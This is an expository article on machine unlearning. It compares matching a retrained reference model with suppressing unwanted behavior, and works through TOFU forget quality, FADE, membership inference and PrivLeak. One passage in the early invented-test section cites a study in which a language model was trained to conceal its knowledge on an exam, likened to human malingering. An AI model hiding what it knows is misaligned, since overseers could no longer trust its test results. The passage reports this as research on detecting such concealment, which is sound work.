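# Matching a counterfactual reference model versus minimizing an unwanted behavior

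## Two targets for changing a model: match a reference or minimize a behavior

Machine learning models get their behavior from training data, and developers often want to change that behavior after training. For example, a user may ask a company to delete personal records that a model was trained on, or a laboratory may find that its chatbot gives useful advice on culturing a pathogen. Training a new model without the data in question would settle the first request and might help with the second problem, but training a large model again for every complaint costs far too much. *Machine unlearning* is the study of cheaper methods, most of which adjust the weights of the existing model.

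Designers of methods for changing a model use two definitions of success. With a *matching target*, the method succeeds if the changed model is close to a reference, such as a model trained without the deleted data. With a *suppression target*, it succeeds if the model shows as little of an unwanted behavior as possible while staying useful. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes nearly the same distinction, between removing the influence of data and suppressing outputs, and calls the two "fundamentally different goals". The choice also arises outside unlearning, in training with rewards and in designing agents that should cause few side effects.

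*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) uses both targets, depending on the application. When the examples to be forgotten have biased labels, the goal is the highest possible error on them, since the model should never reproduce those labels. When a person has asked for deletion on privacy grounds, the goal is an error only as high as that of a model retrained without the data, because an unusually high error can reveal whose data was removed.

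### The targets in symbols

The *forget set* contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set* contains the examples on which the model should stay as it was. Developers make a *retrained model* by training from scratch, or fine-tuning again, on the retain set alone. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so the same data can produce many slightly different models.

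Write P_model for the probabilities with which the treated model gives its outputs, P_ref for those of the reference, and D for some measure of distance. The matching target is then:

minimize D(P_model, P_ref)

D is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so zero is the best possible result. A model can differ from the reference in either direction. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FaLW*, say that a model under-forgets an example if it gives the correct label a clearly higher probability than the retrained model does, and over-forgets it if the probability is clearly lower.

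For suppression, let u(output) be a score for how bad an output is, E the average over prompts and outputs, and c a floor on performance elsewhere:

minimize E[u(output)] subject to performance ≥ c

*Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) is a clear example of minimizing a behavior. Its methods brought the rate of harmful answers, as judged by a moderation model, close to zero, while usefulness on ordinary prompts stayed near the original model's. On harmful prompts the treated models produced nonsense, which the paper treats as the expected result. Harmless nonsense counts as success under this target because the target doesn't specify what a good answer would be. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) sets a floor on usefulness by requiring that the training loss on the retain set exceed the original model's by at most a chosen fraction. The paper's "reference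 model" is the original, unmodified model, used to set this floor and not as an example of successful forgetting.

The suppression formula doesn't specify when the model has forgotten enough. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives the right answer. Lowering that probability from 1% to 0.1% raises the loss from 4.6 to 6.9, and the loss keeps rising without limit as the probability nears zero. Entesari and colleagues warn that maximizing it can make training collapse. *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) adds a stopping rule. Once the loss on the forget set stays above a threshold, the method can turn off the forgetting pressure and train only on the retain set. But the user picks the threshold, and setting it to match a model trained without the data would require that retrained model or an estimate of it.

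### An invented test with three scores

In this hypothetical example, a developer deletes one topic from a model and then tests it with 100 four-choice questions on that topic. The original model scores 70%, the retrained model 32% and a heavily suppressed model 4%. All three do equally well on everything else. Random guessing would average 25%.

The retrained model beats the guesser because some answers follow from neighboring subjects or appear in retained documents. The same is true of real tests. *SHRED* (2026) compared the correct answers in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, with the texts that developers are supposed to delete for it. On the cybersecurity questions, only 46.1% of the answers shared even one long keyword with those texts, and many of the matches were accidental. Deleting the texts therefore gives no reason to expect a score of 25%. *Large Language Model Unlearning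 via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) nevertheless treats accuracy close to 25% as success, which is also a matching target, with an imaginary guesser as the reference.

The 4% model is the best of the three under the suppression target, because all three models meet the floor and a lower score on the deleted topic means less of the unwanted behavior. It fails under the matching target because its score is 28 points away from the retrained model's.

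A guesser would score 4% or lower on 100 such questions only about once in 57 million attempts, so the suppressed model's choices must depend on which option is correct. Psychologists use this reasoning to catch people who fake a disability. *Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering during forensic psychiatric examinations* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed to be unable to do simple sums. Tsuji repeatedly asked him which of two small sets of coins was worth more, and he chose wrongly more than ten times in a row. A guesser would get ten in a row wrong with a probability of (1/2)^10, about 0.1%, so the suspect must have worked out the right answers in order to avoid them.

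A person who knows nothing about the deleted topic could use the suppressed model to score above chance, even though the model has supposedly lost the topic. The model's answer to a four-option question is wrong 96% of the time, so a person who rules out that answer and picks at random among the other three would score 32% on average, compared with 25% for guessing among all four.

This inference holds only if the model chooses one of the four options every time and the position of the correct option varies. A model that refuses or prints gibberish will also score near zero if the grader counts that as wrong, but that score isn't evidence of knowledge. A chance-level score doesn't prove ignorance either. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that 45–50% of people who fake a deficit deliberately mix right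 and wrong answers to score at chance, and that the standard test catches only 40–60% of fakers. Language models can hide knowledge in a similar way. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), a model was trained to conceal its answers on a general knowledge exam. By the paper's readout, it still recognized the concealed answers at a rate of 0.85, compared with 0.30 for items it did not know.

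### Measuring the distance

The most common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The unit is the nat, from the natural logarithm. Reduce the invented test to two outcomes, right and wrong. The retrained model has P = (0.32, 0.68) and the suppressed model Q = (0.04, 0.96), so

KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.32 ln(0.32/0.04) + 0.68 ln(0.68/0.96) ≈ 0.665 − 0.234 = 0.431 nats.

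KL divergence is not symmetric, and here the direction changes the ranking:

| Model | Score | KL(retrained ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 0.306 | 0.302 |
| Retrained | 32% | 0 | 0 |
| Suppressed | 4% | 0.431 | 0.248 |

In the first direction, suppression moved the model farther from the retrained one than the original was, because this direction heavily penalizes a model that almost never does something the reference does often. In the other direction, suppression moved the model slightly closer. Neither figure is close to zero. Even a zero in this table would be weak evidence that the models match, because two models can both score 32% and be right on different questions. A serious comparison looks at the probabilities on each prompt.

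A method can use a KL term without being a matching method. Kurmanji and colleagues train their model to have a small KL divergence from the original model on the retain set and a large one on the forget set. The forget-set term is a form of suppression, because a larger divergence always improves the objective.

### Why privacy research compares with a world without the data

The counterfactual standard in unlearning comes from research on databases. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database, such as a census, should let nobody learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet a formal version of this goal. In her example, exact heights are secret, but a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who hears that Terry Gross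 is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman learns little from that remark alone, but can use the database to work out her height, even if she is not in it.

The general proof follows the same pattern. An informant who knows the data scrambles a secret with a key computed from the database's answers. The scrambled message is noise to an outsider, but every user of the database can compute the key. This works whenever users cannot predict the answers in advance, which is also what makes a database worth consulting. The argument does not apply to a database that returns nothing. Cryptographers can reach a similar absolute goal for secret messages because the recipient holds a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas the user of a database is also the attacker.

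In the terms used above, Dalenius had set a suppression target, with zero leakage as the aim and usefulness as the floor, and Dwork showed that the zero and the floor are incompatible. Her replacement compares two worlds, one with a person's record and one without it. A randomized procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D1 and D2 that differ in one record and for any set S of results,

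Pr[K(D1) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D2) ∈ S]

The result is then nearly the same with or without the person. A harmful disclosure can still happen, but not because that person's record was included. The condition is also easy to meet for simple questions. For example, one record changes a count by at most 1, so random noise on the scale of 1/ε is enough. Protection is weaker for groups, because the factor grows to e^(cε) for c people together.

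Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, carried the idea over to trained models. Let X be the model after deletion and Y a model trained without the deleted example, both random. They are *(ε, δ)-indistinguishable* if, for every set T of possible models,

Pr[X ∈ T] ≤ e^ε Pr[Y ∈ T] + δ

and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105. If 10% of retrained models have some property, then at most about 11% of the unlearned ones may have it, plus δ, a small allowance for cases where the bound fails. Actual retraining meets the condition with both numbers at zero. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas ε caps it. Carried over to the answers in the invented test, with δ at zero, the suppressed model would need an ε of ln 8, about 2.1, because the retrained model is right eight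 times as often. The original would need only 0.8.

Guo and colleagues also explain why it is not enough for a deletion method to bring the weights close to those of a retrained model. In a linear model where each training example controls its own weight, that weight stays at exactly zero if the example is absent. If a deletion method leaves the weight tiny but not zero, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects it can still see that the example was there. Their method covers linear classifiers, where they can bound the leftover error and hide it with noise.

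For neural networks, researchers mostly fall back on measurement. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which entrants had to produce 512 unlearned models that matched 512 secret retrained ones. The score was based on an estimate of ε for each forgotten example. Retrained models scored about 0.19 and the winning entry about 0.12. Raising the loss on the forget set, the crudest form of suppression, scored about 0.06, a poor match even on a small image model. Some researchers, including Yoon, Jun and No (2026) in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for closeness to retraining.

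### The relearning test

A model's outputs can look right while the knowledge remains in its weights. In a *relearning test*, researchers fine-tune the treated model, often on a small amount of related data, and measure how quickly the lost capability returns.

The result of a relearning test means little without a retrained model as a control. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), classifiers retrained without one of ten classes scored 0% on the missing class. After the paper's relearning procedure, they scored between 12% and 54%, depending on the class. Those models had no hidden memory of the class to recover, so a similar rise in an unlearned model would not be evidence of hidden memory. The result also depends on how answers are scored. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that fine-tuning restored the original performance on four-choice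 questions when the most probable letter was taken as the answer, but not to a similar degree when the most probable text was used.

The two targets also differ on how slowly a model should relearn what it has unlearned. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) treats this delay as something to maximize. If the target is to match a retrained reference, however, a model that resists relearning for much longer than the reference has overshot.

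### References that exist, could exist or can only be imagined

Sometimes the reference model already exists. If a model learned the unwanted knowledge during fine-tuning, the model from before fine-tuning can serve as the reference. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) uses this in a proof, where subtracting the fine-tuning update from the weights recovers the earlier model exactly. The subtraction also removes everything else the model learned during fine-tuning.

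If the model learned the knowledge during its main training run, the reference model could be trained but usually hasn't been. Training it is expensive, and, as Liu points out, it is hard to find everything that should be left out, such as every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one).

Other references are purely hypothetical. Liu asks who a language model should think Joe Biden is, if not a politician. Several answers are equally plausible, and they lead to very different KL divergences. The same difficulty arises outside language when designers judge an agent against an inaction baseline, the state of the world had the agent done nothing. Once the agent has acted, nobody can observe that world, so the designers have to simulate or predict it, and any mistake they make becomes part of the target.

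## Deleting fictitious authors: the TOFU benchmark and its retrained model

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made the retrained model easy to build by inventing the facts to be forgotten. TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is a benchmark (a shared dataset with a scoring method) about 200 fictitious authors. Each author has 20 question-answer pairs, for a total of 4,000.

The language model GPT-4 wrote the biographies. No existing model had been trained on text about these fictitious authors, so a model fine-tuned on the 4,000 pairs could only have learned about them from those pairs. The researchers fine-tuned two models, one of which was Llama-2-7B. Before fine-tuning, its answers reproduced about 36% of the wording of the correct answers, mostly by repeating the question. After fine-tuning, they reproduced 98%.

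Details about invented people can still be guessable. In a trial run of 50 authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words like "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". For the final version, the researchers specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs, and took title words from a list of real books.

The authors stand in for a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and asks a company to delete that information. TOFU has three forget sets:

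| Forget set | Authors to forget | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 40 |
| 5% | 10 | 200 |
| 10% | 20 | 400 |

The researchers make the retrained model by fine-tuning the same starting model on only the other authors. Two graphics cards are enough for this because the main training run doesn't have to be repeated. An unlearning method starts from the model that has seen all 200 authors, and the computation it uses is allowed to grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set.

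### The truth ratio

The researchers needed a number that shows whether a model knows an answer, even if it words the answer differently. For every question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same style. For example, one author writes historical fiction, and a wrong answer gives the genre as romance. Let P(a|q) be the probability that the model assigns to answer a after question q, and |a| the length of the answer in tokens. The *truth ratio* is then:

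R = [average of P(wrong answer|q)^(1/|wrong answer|)] / P(paraphrase|q)^(1/|paraphrase|)

The exponents make answers of different lengths comparable. If a paraphrase of the correct answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.32, the whole phrase has probability 0.16. Because there are two tokens, its score is the square root, 0.4. If the five wrong answers score 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 on the same scale, their average is 0.08. The truth ratio is then 0.08/0.4 = 0.2, which means the model gives the correct answer a length-adjusted probability five times the average for the wrong ones.

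A retrained model might give the paraphrase 0.10 and the wrong answers the same average of 0.08, for a ratio of 0.8. If a suppression method pushed the paraphrase down to 0.01 and left the wrong answers at 0.08, the ratio would be 8, and the model would be avoiding the truth. A model that produces gibberish might give every answer 0.001, for a ratio of 1, which is close to the retrained model's.

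The truth ratio has performed well in later tests. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models on the facts in the 10% forget set and 30 on similar data without them, then checked how well 12 metrics distinguished the two groups. The truth ratio did best, ranking a model that knew the facts above one that didn't about 95% of the time.

### Forget quality

One question proves little, so TOFU compares all the truth ratios on the forget set. The comparison uses the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value x, let F_U(x) be the share of questions on which the treated model has a truth ratio of x or less, and F_R(x) the same share for the retrained model. The test looks for the largest gap:

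D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|

Suppose the retrained model's ratios on five questions are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, and the treated model's are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2. Three of the treated model's five ratios are at or below x = 0.5, and none of the retrained model's are, so D is 0.6.

The test then converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. When each model answers n questions, the formula in the TOFU paper simplifies to

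p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²), with a maximum of 1.

Maini and colleagues call this p-value the *forget quality*. A high value means the test detects no difference between the treated model and the retrained one. A value below 0.05, the usual threshold in statistics, counts as failure. Forget quality is a matching target because a truth ratio that is too high or too low lowers it. It needs only one model of each kind, whereas the NeurIPS competition needed 512.

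The researchers checked the test on models whose training history they knew. It gave a p-value of 0.90 for two different models fine-tuned on the same data and tested on that data. It gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹ for the retrained model and one trained on all the data, using the 10% forget set. Comparisons between models retrained without different numbers of authors gave p-values between 0.77 and 0.99 on forgotten questions.

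The original Llama-2-7B was never trained on any of the fictitious authors, so it should have as little information about the deleted ones as the retrained model does. Maini and colleagues report that the test cannot distinguish the two models, but the p-values were 0.003 on the 10% set and 0.03 on the 5% set, both below the threshold. The models probably differ because the retrained one learned from the remaining authors how TOFU answers are usually written. Having no information about the deleted authors is therefore not enough to match the retrained model.

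The score for usefulness, *model utility*, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements, so it falls close to zero if any one of them does. The measurements are the probability of the correct answer, the overlap in wording and a version of the truth ratio, each taken separately on questions about the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts.

### Four baseline methods and their results

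The paper tests four simple methods. L(forget) is the average cross-entropy loss per token of the correct answers on the forget set, and L(retain) is the same average on the retain set.

| Method | What training minimizes |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −L(forget) |
| Gradient difference | −L(forget) + L(retain) |
| KL minimization | −L(forget) + KL(original ‖ current) on the retain set |
| "I don't know" training | L(forget questions, answered with "I don't know") + L(retain) |

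None of these formulas includes the retrained model. The "original" model in the KL term is the model before unlearning, and it is used only to preserve the remaining knowledge. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL minimization all push the loss on the deleted answers ever higher, so they are suppression methods, even though forget quality measures how closely their results match the retrained model.

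"I don't know" training does have a natural stopping point, but its target model behaves differently from the retrained one. In an example from *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the model is asked to name a geology author born in Karachi on a certain date. The deleted answer is Hina Ameen. The retrained model makes up a name, Anaya Jehangir, instead of refusing, because it has learned that such questions have answers. A refusal hides the deleted name, but it also makes the treated model easy to tell from the retrained one.

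None of the four methods reached the 0.05 threshold for forget quality on the 1% forget set. Forget quality never rose above 0.01 with Llama-2-7B and stayed under 0.001 with the smaller Phi-1.5. Short training may be part of the reason, because five passes over 40 questions in batches of 32 allow only about ten weight updates. But doubling the number of passes did not bring Phi-1.5 up to the threshold.

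Some models reached a high forget quality on the larger forget sets, but by then they were nearly useless. After two passes of KL minimization, a Llama model answered a question about an author's plans with "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". The damage was greatest on material similar to what was deleted. Removing ten authors with gradient difference sharply reduced performance on the remaining fictitious authors, reduced it less on real authors, and hardly changed it on general facts.

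Maini and colleagues acknowledge that a model producing gibberish can get a high forget quality, because it may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. They use model utility to catch such cases. Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) report one in *Temper-Then-Tilt*. They applied RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activations on the forget set, to the 5% set. The resulting model scored 0.53 on forget quality, far above the threshold, but 0.000 on model utility.

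### Why a p-value is not a distance

A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the gap between the models. The formula above gives these values for the three forget sets:

| Largest gap D | 1% set (40 questions) | 5% set (200) | 10% set (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.0007 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

A treated model with a gap of 0.2 passes easily on the 1% set and fails badly on the others. The TOFU paper's figures show the same effect. Before any unlearning, the model that had seen all the authors scored 5 × 10⁻⁴ on the 1% set, 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ on the 5% set and 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% set. Working backwards through the formula gives gaps of about 0.45, 0.41 and 0.33, so the model scored best on the 1% set even though it was farthest from the retrained model there.

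This complicates comparisons between forget sets. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) found that most current methods pass on the 1% set. On the 10% set, with models of one and three billion parameters, only the paper's own method and *negative preference optimization* (NPO) passed. NPO is a form of gradient ascent whose updates shrink as the deleted answers become less probable than they were under the original model. The paper attributes the difference to the greater difficulty of forgetting 20 authors. That may well be part of the reason, but the test is also stricter with 400 questions than with 40.

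*CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark that gives fictitious authors faces as well as biographies, tested the p-value. It trained ten models on 10%, 20%, up to 100% of a dataset, and compared each with the model trained on all of it. A good measure of distance should show the models getting steadily closer as the shared data grows, but the p-value sometimes didn't. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) uses forget quality only to choose settings for each method and reports other metrics as its main results, arguing that a p-value doesn't measure how strongly a model has forgotten.

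Even a p-value above the threshold shows only that the test found no difference, and a test with 40 questions can easily miss one. As with total scores, two models could also match overall while holding information about different authors.

### Which answer the test looks at, and FADE

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, criticize forget quality on different grounds. The "reference" in their title is the answer whose probability the test measures, which in TOFU is the paraphrase. They show that the score can change drastically when this answer is worded differently.

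They used gradient ascent to remove the 1% set from Llama-3.1-8B. They report forget quality as a base-10 logarithm, so 0 is perfect and the threshold of 0.05 is about −1.3. The score improved from −20.73 before unlearning to −5.03 after. But when they replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, the treated model scored −31.05. An exact test with 40 questions can't go below about −22.7, so −31.05 is best read as complete separation. The model had forgotten very little. When asked about a deleted author's parents, it still replied word for word that the father was a florist and the mother a game developer.

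With a score of −5.03, this model still clearly fails TOFU's test. But the example shows that forget quality can improve by more than 15 orders of magnitude while a model continues to recite the deleted text. A researcher who used the score to compare methods or judge a method's progress would have been misled.

Cho and colleagues propose a metric that doesn't depend on prepared answers, called *Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence*, or FADE. For each question, they sample 100 answers from the retrained model and 100 from the treated one, and measure how probable each model finds the other's answers:

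FADE = E over retrained answers [ln(P_retrained / P_treated)] + E over treated answers [ln(P_treated / P_retrained)]

FADE is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, so its ranking doesn't depend on a choice of direction, as the ranking in the invented test with three scores did. In that test, FADE would be 0 for the retrained model, 0.61 for the original and 0.68 for the suppressed one, so the suppressed model would be farther from the retrained model than the original is.

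Training is partly random, so even two retrained models have a FADE above zero. Cho and colleagues measured this floor by training with different random seeds. None of the five unlearning methods they tried on TOFU reached it. NPO and a method based on preferring refusals leveled off far above the floor, while gradient ascent and gradient difference moved farther from it as training continued. The fifth method, inverted hinge loss, had almost perfect forget quality on the 10% set and good model utility, but the resulting model answered "the the the the" when asked for the profession of a deleted author's father.

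That question shows what the other metrics miss. The retrained model has never heard of the author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, but it makes sensible guesses about the father, such as a videographer, a dermatologist or an accountant. Retrained models with other seeds favor similar guesses. The negative log-probabilities for "a professional videographer" were:

| Model | Negative log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|
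| Three retrained models | 1.2, 2.8 and 6.4 |
| Refusal training | 14.4 |
| NPO | 25.1 |
| Inverted hinge loss | 181.6 |
| Gradient difference | 1,520 |
| Gradient ascent | 1,856 |

A value of 1.2 corresponds to a probability of about 30%, and 25.1 to about one in 80 billion. Methods that only lower probabilities also eliminate the wrong answers that a model never trained on the fictitious authors would give.

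The paper found the same pattern in image generators. Researchers usually judge the removal of a painter's style by whether a classifier still recognizes it. By this measure, two methods, EDiff and ESD, removed Monet's style from 99% and 100% of the images. Their FADE scores were 334.7 and 180.9, compared with 84.4 for the untreated model and 0.27 for a pair of retrained models. The retrained models had not learned Monet's style, so they consistently used some other recognizable style. The treated models produced pictures with no particular style, so an observer could tell that something had been removed.

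FADE has weaknesses of its own. Like forget quality, it needs the retrained model. A few nearly impossible answers can dominate the score, because the logarithm has no upper limit. It also measures only how far apart two models are, so a model that produces gibberish can score worse than one that recites a deleted biography, even though someone whose data is at stake would care a great deal about the difference.

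### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Unlearning methods have improved considerably since the four baselines. The table gives average forget quality with Llama-3.1-8B from two papers that both tested NPO and SimNPO. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that adjusts for answer length and doesn't compare with the original model.

| Method | Tested by | 1% set | 5% set | 10% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULIP | Kim and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
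| Temper-Then-Tilt | Block and colleagues | not reported | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| NPO | Block and colleagues | not reported | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| NPO | Kim and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| SimNPO | Block and colleagues | not reported | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| SimNPO | Kim and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

TULIP and Temper-Then-Tilt both pass on every reported set and keep most of the model's usefulness. Their scores are close to the original paper's scores for retrained models compared with each other, so the differences between the two methods mean little.

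Temper-Then-Tilt is designed as a matching method. It leaves the original model's weights unchanged and trains a small classifier to estimate whether a piece of text comes from the retain set. At each token, the method flattens the model's probabilities and then multiplies them by the classifier's estimates. With a perfect classifier and no flattening, the result would be exactly the distribution of the retained data. The method flattens the probabilities because models often assign extremely high probability to memorized text, so a small classifier error could otherwise let the model reproduce it.

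TULIP targets a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Kim and colleagues copied single hidden states from the model trained on the deleted authors into the retrained model. The retrained model predicted 61% of the tokens in the deleted answers by itself and all of them with the copied states, so the answer was already present in the middle of the network and the later layers only had to read it out. For each token, TULIP estimates the layer where the answer first becomes readable and trains the model until the hidden state there no longer points toward it.

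This is still suppression, since the training doesn't use the retrained model. But TULIP's loss is lowest when the hidden state is neutral about the deleted token, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing the model away from it. That may be why a TULIP model can behave so much like a retrained one. When asked about the geologist from Karachi, both models gave the same invented name, Anaya Jehangir.

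The results are less robust than the top row suggests. On the 10% set, TULIP's score fell from 0.72 to 0.16 with a three-billion-parameter model. When Kim and colleagues stored the large model's weights at 4-bit precision, a common way to save memory, its score on the 5% set fell from 0.89 to 0.30.

The NPO and SimNPO rows show how much the scores depend on tuning. The two papers used the same model, forget sets and test, but SimNPO scored 0.75 on the 5% set in one and 0.04 in the other. Block and colleagues chose each method's settings mainly by forget quality, which takes a retrained model to measure. A company with a real deletion request doesn't have a retrained model, and if it did, it could use that model instead of unlearning.

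Dorna and colleagues avoided this by choosing settings using only metrics that need no retrained model. They then ranked eight methods by a combined score for forgetting, privacy and usefulness, and SimNPO came first with 0.53. The retrained model scored only 0.58, because the forgetting part of the score is highest for a model that retains as little as possible. On that part, the retrained model scored 0.31 and gradient difference scored 0.97, although gradient difference removed so much that its privacy score was close to zero.

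## Forgetting too much: how pushing past the retrained model exposes deleted data

A model retrained without a fictitious author can only guess at that author's life, but an image classifier retrained without one photograph of a goldfish will often still recognize the fish because it has seen other goldfish. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained Swin-T, a classifier with about 28 million parameters, on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They chose a random 1% of the training images (about 900) for deletion.

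The retrained model classified 61.5% of the deleted images correctly, almost the same as its 60.9% on images from outside the training data. The original model scored 99.96% on the deleted images. A matching method should therefore lower that score to about 61%. A score of zero would be farther from the retrained model's score than the original model's score is.

### Membership inference

In a *membership inference* attack, someone with an example and access to a model tries to work out whether the example was in the training data. The attacker gets the model's probability for the correct label, converts it to a loss, and does the same for similar examples that the model never trained on. Training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model trained on the example.

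Suppose that unseen photographs mostly have losses between 0.1 and 3. The original model gives the correct label of a training photograph a probability of 0.999, for a suspiciously low loss of 0.001. A retrained model might give it 0.6, for an unremarkable loss of 0.5. If an unlearning method pushes the probability down to 0.00001, the loss is 11.5, which is suspiciously high. An attacker who checks for both unusually low and unusually high losses will identify the photograph and also learn that somebody wanted it removed. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient whose record a hospital deletes from a diagnostic model. Any sign that the record was once there links the patient to the disease.

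Golatkar and colleagues called this the *Streisand effect* in 2020. The singer Barbra Streisand sued in 2003 to have a photograph of her house removed from a website, and the lawsuit made the photograph famous.

A high loss alone does not prove that an image was deleted, because a blurred or mislabeled photograph can have a high loss even in a model that never saw it. Mirlach and colleagues divide the treated model's probability for the correct label by the average probability from four models trained without the deleted images. They summarize the attack with an *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen deleted image scores higher on this ratio than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 50% means the attack does no better than chance. An AUC of 0% reveals as much as 100%, because the attacker can reverse the rule.

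| Model, 1% deleted | Accuracy on deleted images | Accuracy on unseen images | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.96% | 61.2% | 87.8% |
| Retrained | 61.5% | 60.9% | 49.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 63.7% | 60.6% | 25.0% |
| ReGUn | 52.9% | 52.3% | 45.1% |

Bad Teacher is an older method that trains the model to copy an incompetent model on the deleted images and a competent one on the retained images. Its accuracy almost perfectly matches the retrained model's. But an attacker who reversed the rule could tell a deleted image from an unseen one 75% of the time. Accuracy depends only on which label the model ranks first, and with 200 classes the top label can have a probability of just 3%. Such low confidence in a correct label may reveal that the image was deleted.

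### Copying the model's behavior on unseen images

The ideal training target would be the retrained model's own predictions on the deleted images, but the purpose of unlearning is to avoid building that model. Mirlach and colleagues' method, ReGUn, instead uses the original model's predictions on *held-out* images, which the developer kept out of training.

For each batch of deleted images, ReGUn draws held-out images with the same mix of classes. It runs the original model on them and averages the predictions into a single distribution q. It then adjusts the weights to minimize

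λ_f × [average of KL(q ‖ P_model) over the deleted images] + λ_r × L(retain),

where the two λs set the balance between forgetting and preserving performance. Unlike a suppression loss, the first term has a stopping point. If the probability of a label drops below its value in q, the same term pushes it back up.

The original model is still influenced by the deleted images, which could make it a poor source for q, so Mirlach and colleagues also tried a retrained model. With 10% of the images deleted, both sources gave results equally close to retraining, because averaging over a batch removes most of the difference between the sources. The retrained model was the better source when they deleted a whole class, which the original model can still recognize in held-out images.

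To measure closeness, they take the differences from the retrained model in four figures, namely the AUC and the accuracy on retained, deleted and unseen images, and average them. In percentage points, the results for Swin-T were:

| Share of images deleted | Original | ReGUn | Best of the nine other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.2 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 19.6 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 23.6 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

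ReGUn needs few held-out images. With 10% deleted, about 90 of them worked at least as well as all 9,000.

The method does best on large deletions and clearly loses accuracy on small ones. With 1% deleted, its accuracy on deleted and unseen images was nearly equal, as it should be, but both were more than eight points below the retrained model's. The AUC of 45% also indicates a slight overshoot. One likely reason is that every image in a batch gets the same target. A batch of 128 photographs covers many classes, so q spreads its probability over many labels, whereas a retrained model predicts each photograph separately and often confidently.

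### PrivLeak: a score with a sign

MUSE, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, applies membership inference to language models. In its news test, the forget set consists of BBC articles with about 0.8 million tokens in total, published after the release of the base model, Llama-2-7B. As in TOFU, the researchers could therefore build the retrained model by fine-tuning. The privacy score is

PrivLeak = [AUC(unlearned) − AUC(retrained)] / AUC(retrained),

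expressed as a percentage. The AUC here runs the opposite way from the one for images, because the benchmark's code, *muse bench*, enters the deleted texts as the ones the model never saw. It is close to 0 for the original model, which finds the deleted articles far more predictable than unseen ones, and 0.47 for the retrained model. A negative PrivLeak therefore means too little forgetting and a positive one too much. The lowest possible score is −100% and the highest is (1 − 0.47)/0.47, or about +113%. Lee and colleagues accept anything within 5% of zero.

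The other columns in this table measure how much the model's output overlaps with the true text or answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Reciting deleted articles | Questions on deleted articles | Questions on retained articles | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8% |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +5.2% |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +24.4% |
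| Gradient ascent + retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | +108.1% |
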